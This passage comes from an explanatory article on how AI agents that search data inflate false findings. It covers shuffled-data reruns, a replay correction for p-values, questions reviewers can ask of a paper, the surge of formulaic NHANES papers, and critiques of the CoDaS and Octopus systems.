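Each of the five changes was made 20 times on the real data and 20 times on data with every column shuffled, giving 100 answers of each kind. The "Yes check" is a statistical test of whether the average answer on the real data is above 50. The "Overlap check" measures how much the answers on real data overlap with those on shuffled data, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. An agent passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

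The checks were tried with GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 public datasets. Five passed both checks, including one about red cards in football and one about mortgage lending. Five failed both, mostly because the agent leaned towards "no" on the real data too. The other, about class sizes in Californian schools, passed only the Yes check. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for mortgage lending, but its overlap with the shuffled data was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for mortgage lending.

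A single run could give a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets, including the six that failed at least one check. For most datasets the classification settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. Rewolinski and colleagues found that the agent sometimes found strong relationships in shuffled data because it either misinterpreted statistical significance or ran several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

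Asking an agent how sure it is takes much less computation than rerunning the analysis, but it doesn't work well. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 slightly different reruns would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual reruns was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning matters most. The estimates clustered between 30 and 70, as if the agent were hedging.

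The datasets are well known, so the model may have been trained on them, and the experiments relied mainly on one agent that is now several versions old. A user can make the checks stricter by using comparison data that contains a weak real signal instead of none. When that signal explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, the red-card and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks.

Failing these checks is more informative than passing them. The question about red cards existed before the agent saw the data, but the kidney question came from searching the registry. If an agent is asked 100 times whether the drug is linked to kidney injury, it will usually find the same 72 against 50 and say yes. On shuffled data it will usually say no. The result would therefore pass both checks even if the excess were due to chance. Shuffling tests a finding like this only if the agent also repeats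 the search on the shuffled data.

### The replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent to find out how much its choice depended on the result, and then use the answer to correct the p-value. An agent that would have reported the kidney comparison whatever the data looked like needs no correction. One that reports the comparison only when it looks significant needs a large one. The method has five steps:

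1. Save the agent's original prompt, its final analysis program and its p-value.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the patients without repeating anyone, each usually a tenth of the original size.
3. Run the saved program on every subsample. Put those with a p-value at or below the original one in a "favourable" group and the rest in an "unfavourable" group.
4. Start a fresh agent, with the original prompt and no memory, on some subsamples from each group.
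5. Ask each agent to state the analysis it chose, and count how often it matches the original in each group.

The subsamples are small because the kidney excess, if it is a fluke, is already present in the original patients' data. The excess is about two standard errors in the full data but averages only about 0.6 standard errors in a random tenth of it, so each subsample is closer to a new sample of patients. Step 3 adds almost no time, since in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.

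If p is the original p-value, F the share of matches in the favourable group and U the share in the unfavourable group, then

corrected p = p × F / (p × F + (1 − p) × U)

Suppose fresh agents choose the kidney comparison in 30% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of the unfavourable ones. The corrected value is 0.04 × 0.30 / (0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.10), or 0.11. If both shares were 10%, the value would stay at 0.04.

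In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. Luna chose that analysis again 12.6% of the time in the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the time in the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.0433. Because these rates are estimates, Gunsilius and colleagues also calculate an upper limit for the corrected p-value and call the result significant only if that limit is below 0.05. The limit here was 0.052, so the result narrowly failed. Luna's immigration result passed, although its p-value rose from 0.0123 to 0.0299.

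The simulations are encouraging. The first used a simple selection rule in place of an agent, so the exact correction was known. With 100 reruns in each group, the method's result matched the exact correction's 98% of the time. The next simulation used Luna on the simulated employment trials, with 240 reruns for each trial. The table shows how often each approach gave a significant result.

| True effect on employment | Luna's own p-value | After replay correction | One test planned in advance |
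|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2% | 5% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

With 640 reruns, the false positive rate for trials without an effect was 5.1%. Across the 102 shuffled versions of real studies, the correction cut the false positive rate from 97.1% to 5.9%. In the wellness trial, three of 34 false findings remained after the correction.

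The replay correction missed about half of the smaller effects, while a planned test missed about a fifth. Part of this loss of power arose because Luna sometimes picked an outcome that the programme did not affect. In the trials where it picked an affected outcome, the correction kept 56% of the findings.

Luna's choice of analysis depended so strongly on the data that it chose its original analysis again in about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the unfavourable ones. In 19 of the 99 trials without an effect, no rerun chose the original analysis, so the method had nothing to compare and set the p-value to 1. An open request such as "find me something interesting" makes it more likely that no rerun will repeat the original analysis.

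The correction also rests on several assumptions:

- Nobody changed the prompt after seeing results. As with shuffled reruns, the method covers the agent's choices and not the user's.
- The agent's program works, and the agent describes its analysis accurately. For weaker models, Gunsilius and colleagues recommend that a stronger one check the matches.
- The agent's preference for significant results is about as strong with a tenth of the patients as with all of them. More reruns can't fix a mismatch here.
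- The patients are independent of one another. If they are not, because they share a hospital for instance, whole hospitals have to go into a subsample together.
- The p-value would have been valid if someone had planned the test.

The last of these matters most for a registry. If doctors gave the drug to sicker patients, the p-value would have been wrong even for a planned test, and the correction would not fix that error. Rare outcomes are also a problem. A tenth of the 2,000 patients in the kidney comparison would include about 12 injuries, too few for a regression with several adjustments. The team would therefore need larger subsamples, which would keep more of the original fluke in the data. Nobody has yet tested the method on hospital records.

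### What the checks cannot replace

Only the shuffled rerun and the replay correction can restore a valid p-value after a search, and they test different claims. The shuffled rerun tests whether the drug is linked to anything the agent could have reported. It is valid only if the team can rerun the whole search and shuffles labels only among comparable patients. The replay correction tests the reported analysis, but its guarantee is approximate and holds only for large samples. Empirical calibration gives a valid p-value if the controls are good, but only for a hypothesis that did not come from the data. The m-value and the sanity checks can only show that a result is suspect.

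A registry result needs one correction for the search and another for bias. In principle, a team could build the bias calibration into the saved program, so that the replay starts from a p-value that already allows for bias. Nobody seems to have tested the two corrections together.

A valid p-value would not correct the estimated size of the effect. In the minimum-wage study, the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043, but the estimate remained three workers per restaurant. The kidney estimate would also stay at 22 excess injuries, and a new study planned to detect an effect that large would probably have too few patients.

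Testing the result on new patients gives an estimate that the search did not inflate, and it does not require the missing log, the wording of the old prompts or access to the original model. New patients do not remove confounding, so the negative controls are worth running at the second hospital too. The checks that need no new patients are most useful for deciding which results to test there. A p-value of 0.61 from the shuffled reruns would mean that the agent's report had added almost nothing to what the team knew before the search, so the team would have no special reason to test the kidney result at the next hospital. It would not show that the drug is safe for the kidneys.

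## Judging a finished study

Rerunning an agent requires the original prompt, data and model. A reviewer, editor or clinician usually has only the finished paper, but can still learn a lot by looking for its answers to six questions.

### Six questions to ask of a paper

The answers below are what invented papers on the registry's blood-pressure drug might contain.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
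|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hypothesis, and when? | "A kidney specialist proposed it. We registered the plan in March and received the outcomes in May." | "We hypothesised that the drug harms the kidneys." |
| Which patients suggested it? | "An agent found it at hospital A. All patients in this paper come from hospital B." | The paper describes one cohort from start to finish |
| How many analyses did the team and the model try? | "The agent ran 212 analyses. The supplement lists them all, with code." | "We corrected for multiple testing", with no number |
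| What stayed sealed? | "The hospital's data office held the outcomes and ran our program once." | "We used a held-out set", without saying who could open it or how often |
| How did the model extract the variables? | "We froze the prompt, then blinded readers checked 1,000 random notes in each group." | "The model was 96% accurate." |
| What did someone replicate, and where? | "The same program gave this estimate at a third hospital." | "The result was robust in sensitivity analyses." |

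The phrase "We hypothesised" doesn't show that a hypothesis came before the result, because a model can write it just as easily afterwards. A strong answer to a later question can make up for a weak answer to an earlier one. For example, a team that lost count of its analyses can still have a sound result if it then ran one fixed test on patients whose data had been kept sealed.

If a reader can't answer a question from the paper, they should assume the worse answer. Sealing outcomes takes effort, so a team that did it has good reason to mention it. The answer matters because a significant result from an agent that searched freely is much weaker evidence than one from a planned test.

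These six questions cover false findings caused by searching and by extraction errors. Even if a paper answers them all well, a drug effect it reports could still be due to confounding, so a reader should also check when follow-up started and whether the team ran negative controls.

### The surge of NHANES papers

Many published papers would do badly on these questions. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched PubMed and Scopus for papers that use NHANES to link one factor, such as a blood marker, to one disease. They looked for titles that combined "NHANES" with "association" or "correlation" and with "cross-sectional" or "population", and found 341 papers published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023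 and 190 in the part of 2024 covered.

Most of these papers adjusted for variables such as age, sex and smoking, but each presented its one factor as if nobody had tested any others. Depression was the most common disease, with 28 papers linking it to factors such as vitamin C intake, blood cadmium and muscle mass. None of the 28 corrected for multiple testing. When Suchak and colleagues treated the papers' results as one family of tests and applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, 13 associations remained significant.

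The figure of 13 depends on the correction method. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg correction would have kept all 28 associations, because it keeps every result when all the p-values are below 0.05. The 28 also include only published associations, and nobody knows how many other factors researchers tested. The latest NHANES survey has over 700 variables. If researchers had tested 700 factors against depression, 12 of the 28 associations would still pass Benjamini-Hochberg. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for about a dozen of them, although confounding may still explain some.

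The others look weaker. Thirteen of the 28 p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05. About four would fall in that range if all 28 papers had tested real effects with 80% power, and about 17 would if none of the effects were real. Small real effects would also produce more p-values just under 0.05, so this pattern doesn't show which associations are false.

Many papers also used only some of the available years without giving a reason, including ten of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation. Two of them tested the link between that measure and diabetes, one on data from 2003 to 2018 and the other on data from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. A reader can't tell whether the researchers tried other years first.

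Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers published between January 2021 and July 2025 that studied the same factor and disease as at least one other paper. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same score for diet and lifestyle to chronic kidney disease. The later five are not independent replications, because all six draw on the same survey, often on the same participants.

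Repeated findings can also draw attention away from better work. Three of the papers reported that people with low vitamin D have more depression, but Diaz-Amaya and colleagues found that the association in NHANES disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, compared with two for the more careful one.

Other datasets show a similar surge. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) identified nine with signs of mass-produced papers, including MIMIC and UK Biobank. Researchers published 23,005 papers using these datasets in 2025, about twice as many as expected from earlier trends.

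### How much of the surge AI caused

Nobody has measured AI's share of the 341 papers. Suchak and colleagues inferred it from the papers' timing and repetitive format, and from the existence of software that feeds NHANES directly into analysis programs. They did not examine how the papers were produced.

Their yearly counts suggest that language models were not the only cause. The count had already reached 33 papers in 2022, eight times the earlier average, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Publishing incentives probably matter too. Papers on the nine datasets rose 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold in the rest of the world between 2022 and 2025.

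Maupin and colleagues showed that AI could have contributed. They had language models rewrite published NHANES papers, changed the years and numbers, and produced three new manuscripts in about two hours each. In a standard plagiarism check, no single source exceeded the usual warning level of 5% of any manuscript. But they note that their results don't show how the real papers were produced. They also can't distinguish paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced papers, from well-meaning researchers who use AI to work outside their field.

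The surge is therefore good evidence of what happens when many people can easily search one dataset, but weak evidence about agents that choose their own hypotheses, because nobody knows whether any of these papers used one.

### What journals and data holders have done

Frontiers, which had published more of the repeated papers than any other publisher, announced the strictest rule. Its policy, described in *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), requires anyone submitting a paper built on simple queries of public data to add new experiments or data from their own institution. Frontiers rejected 1,382 NHANES submissions between May and September 2025. It also warned against blaming AI itself for the repetition.

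The non-profit publisher PLOS announced in September 2025 that its journals would apply common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) describes a stricter policy, under which both publishers stopped considering studies based only on NHANES without further research. Rumi Chunara, an NYU researcher who sometimes uses public data, called the policies reasonable in NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*.

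The Frontiers rule targets the sixth question, about replication, so it doesn't depend on counting the analyses behind a paper, which nobody can do. But a careful team with a registered hypothesis can't meet the rule if it has no laboratory or hospital of its own, and rejected papers can go to other journals. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such policies may have sent weak papers elsewhere more than they reduced their number.

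The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs NHANES, has kept the survey's data open. In January 2026, it pointed out that the law requires federal agencies to make their data public by default (NCHS, 2026). It leaves analysts and the institutions that publish their work responsible for the integrity of the analyses. It also lists errors for reviewers to look for, such as ignoring the survey's weights or treating participants from the same area as independent. Both errors can produce false findings, but the list doesn't include the number of hypotheses tested as something to check.

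Suchak and colleagues go further and propose that data providers give each project an application number, as UK Biobank does. But UK Biobank is one of the nine datasets with signs of mass production, so an application process alone does not prevent a surge. Application numbers would be more useful if providers also published what each project requested and which analyses it ran. In *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) argue more generally that freely available data need safeguards against exploitation.

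### Two AI systems from 2026

The six questions also apply to papers that openly report an AI search. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDaS, a system of agents developed largely at Google. CoDaS searches smartwatch and phone data for biomarkers, which are measurements that indicate a disease or its severity. *Autonomous mechanistic discovery of colorectal cancer vulnerabilities via multi-scale AI swarms* (Baker, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents Octopus, which searched gene activity in colorectal tumours for links with survival.

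| Question | CoDaS | Octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hypothesis? | People chose the outcome in two cohorts and an agent in the third. Agents proposed the biomarkers | The program picked the gene with the strongest link to survival |
| Which patients suggested it? | Part of the cohort that also supplied the test | The same 585 patients who supplied the main p-value |
| How many analyses? | The largest file had 5,508 variables, and agents added combinations of their own | 300 genes, according to the methods |
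| What stayed sealed? | Part of each cohort, though validation results influenced the search | Nothing from the human patients |
| How were the variables obtained? | From devices, questionnaires and blood tests | From laboratory measurements of gene activity |
| What was replicated, and where? | A similar but not identical biomarker in a second cohort | A related test in 86 mice, and none in other patients |

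### The wearable-sensor system

CoDaS links irregular sleep to depression in two cohorts. Among 7,497 adults, those whose sleep duration varied more had higher depression scores, with a correlation of 0.252. Among university students, variation in the time they fell asleep correlated with depression at 0.126. In a third cohort, people who took more steps relative to their resting heart rate had less insulin resistance, an early sign of diabetes.

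Every candidate biomarker goes through eleven checks, two of which provide most of the protection against chance findings. The association must have the same direction in a held-out part of the cohort, and a confidence interval from resampling the validation data must exclude zero. If no information from the held-out participants influenced the search, a biomarker with no real association would pass both checks about 2.5% of the time.

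However, one module tracks how many candidates pass validation and uses this count to decide whether to continue refining them. The language models never see individual patients' outcomes, but they do see each correlation's direction and p-value range. An agent can use that information to choose its next hypothesis, so hiding individual outcomes does not prevent them from influencing the search.

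Most of the other checks do little to expose a chance finding. Three correlation formulas applied to the same people usually give similar results. The system also shuffles the outcomes 1,000 times for each biomarker, but this tests each biomarker by itself and doesn't repeat the search that selected it.

The number of tests matters most for the student data. A correlation of 0.126 across 704 observations has a p-value of about 0.0008. If none of the 5,508 variables in that file were linked to depression, about four would be expected to show a correlation at least that strong by chance. CoDaS dropped variables with too many missing values, which lowers that expected count, but some students contributed several observations, which makes the p-value too small. CoDaS applies a false discovery rate correction, but its agents keep adding candidates after seeing results, so the set of tests is not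 fixed in advance.

The correlation of 0.252 can't be due to chance, because in so large a cohort it would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. Its meaning is less certain, because one of the eight questions on the depression questionnaire is about sleep, which the watch also measures. Some of the correlation may come from that overlap. The new biomarkers explained only 4% more of the variation in depression scores than demographics alone.

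Finding irregular sleep in two cohorts is encouraging but is not a replication, because a search through thousands of variables will often find something similar. To replicate the first result, a team would have to test variation in sleep duration, defined in the same way, once in the students.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They state that they preregistered none of the checks, that the checks overlap, and that the findings need prospective validation. They also warn that the results in the student cohort could be biased because an agent chose the depression questionnaire with the most complete data. That choice probably did little harm, because the completeness of the data contains little information about which biomarkers will correlate with the answers.

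### The colorectal cancer study

Octopus selected 300 genes whose activity varied widely between laboratory-grown tumour cells. It then tested their links with survival in 585 patients and picked IGF2, a growth factor gene. Baker and colleagues conclude that high IGF2 activity makes tumours resistant to 5-fluorouracil, a common chemotherapy drug. They report a p-value of 0.0007 (0.0292 after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction) and a hazard ratio of 1.09, meaning a 9% higher death rate.

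A reader can check these figures against one another without the data. The p-value comes from a log-rank test, which compares survival between two groups, here the patients above and below the median IGF2 activity. The median is a reasonable cut-point because it does not depend on who died. If the death rate in the upper half were only 9% higher, the p-value would be about 0.3, even if all 585 patients had died. A p-value of 0.0007 requires a death rate at least 32% higher.

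The hazard ratio therefore probably comes from a different analysis, such as one that estimates the change in risk for each unit of IGF2 activity. The ratio's confidence interval, 1.02 to 1.16, implies a p-value of about 0.009. Two or three of 300 unrelated genes would have a p-value that low by chance.

The corrected p-value may not account for 300 tests. Benjamini-Hochberg usually multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so going from 0.0007 to 0.0292 implies about 42 tests. With 300 tests, the result would usually be 0.21. It could still be 0.0292 if about seven or more other genes also had very small p-values, but the paper names none. If 300 genes were tested and none was linked to survival, the smallest p-value would be 0.0007 or lower about 19% of the time.

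The survival analysis also can't show resistance to 5-fluorouracil, because Octopus compared all patients by IGF2 activity without separating those who had received the drug from those who had not. If IGF2 is more active in aggressive tumours, patients with high activity would die sooner whatever treatment they had. The paper reports no adjustment for tumour stage.

The only test on separate subjects used 86 mice carrying human tumours and gave a p-value of 0.0373, which is modest support. Baker and colleagues report an average difference in tumour volume of −33.22, but they don't give a unit, say which group they subtracted from which, or say whether the mice received 5-fluorouracil. A better next step would be to run the same survival analysis for IGF2 alone in a second group of patients.

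Some of the wording could mislead a hurried reader. The paper describes the result in the 585 patients as clinical validation, although the search chose IGF2 using data from those same patients. It also calls the system "zero-leakage", which means that patient data never leave the local computer running the language model, not that the search was kept away from the test data.

### What guidelines ask for and what a reader can check

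Reporting guidelines mostly cover the study a team decided to publish. PLOS asks for STROBE, a checklist for observational studies that long predates ChatGPT. Studies that emulate a trial can follow TARGET. Neither checklist has an item for the hypotheses a model tried and dropped. A newer set, *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, is meant to prevent paper mills, duplicate publications and the misuse of statistics in work on open datasets.

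Advice to researchers on using language models goes further, but journals don't have to enforce it. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (Auslander, 2026) asks researchers to choose the statistical test themselves before the analysis and to keep code that others can audit. Its reason is that a model makes it easy to try alternatives until one is significant. These rules would exclude most of the agents in this field, which choose and run their own tests.

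A reader can check from the paper alone whether its figures agree with one another, as with IGF2, and whether the authors explain their choice of years and patients. Searching for earlier papers on the same dataset, factor and disease takes a few minutes and would have exposed many of the 411 repeated papers. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) describes practical steps readers and reviewers can take to recognise formulaic papers.

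A reader can't check how many analyses came before the published one, whether anyone opened the sealed data early, or how often a user reworded the prompt. Careful reading doesn't solve this, since reviewers have passed most reports from agents that reached opposite conclusions on the same data. Authors' signatures don't settle these questions either. Many journals require authors to declare that they had full access to all the data, but *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (Retraction Watch, 2026) questions such declarations in light of a surge of papers using TriNetX, a network of hospital records.

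Better software can make a study's flaws harder to see. CoDaS drafts its own report and copies every figure from a list that ordinary code has calculated. This prevents invented numbers, but it also means consistent figures are no longer a sign of a careful search. CoDaS also leaves out some tables when its models predict no better than chance. That keeps worthless results from looking meaningful, but readers won't see that those analyses failed.

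A reviewer can ask for what the paper leaves out, starting with the search log, the code and the name of whoever held the sealed outcomes. If an agent did the search, the reviewer can also ask for 20 reruns on shuffled data. If the team kept no log and did not seal the outcomes, the reviewer can ask it to run the same program once on patients from another hospital or to present the finding as a hypothesis.
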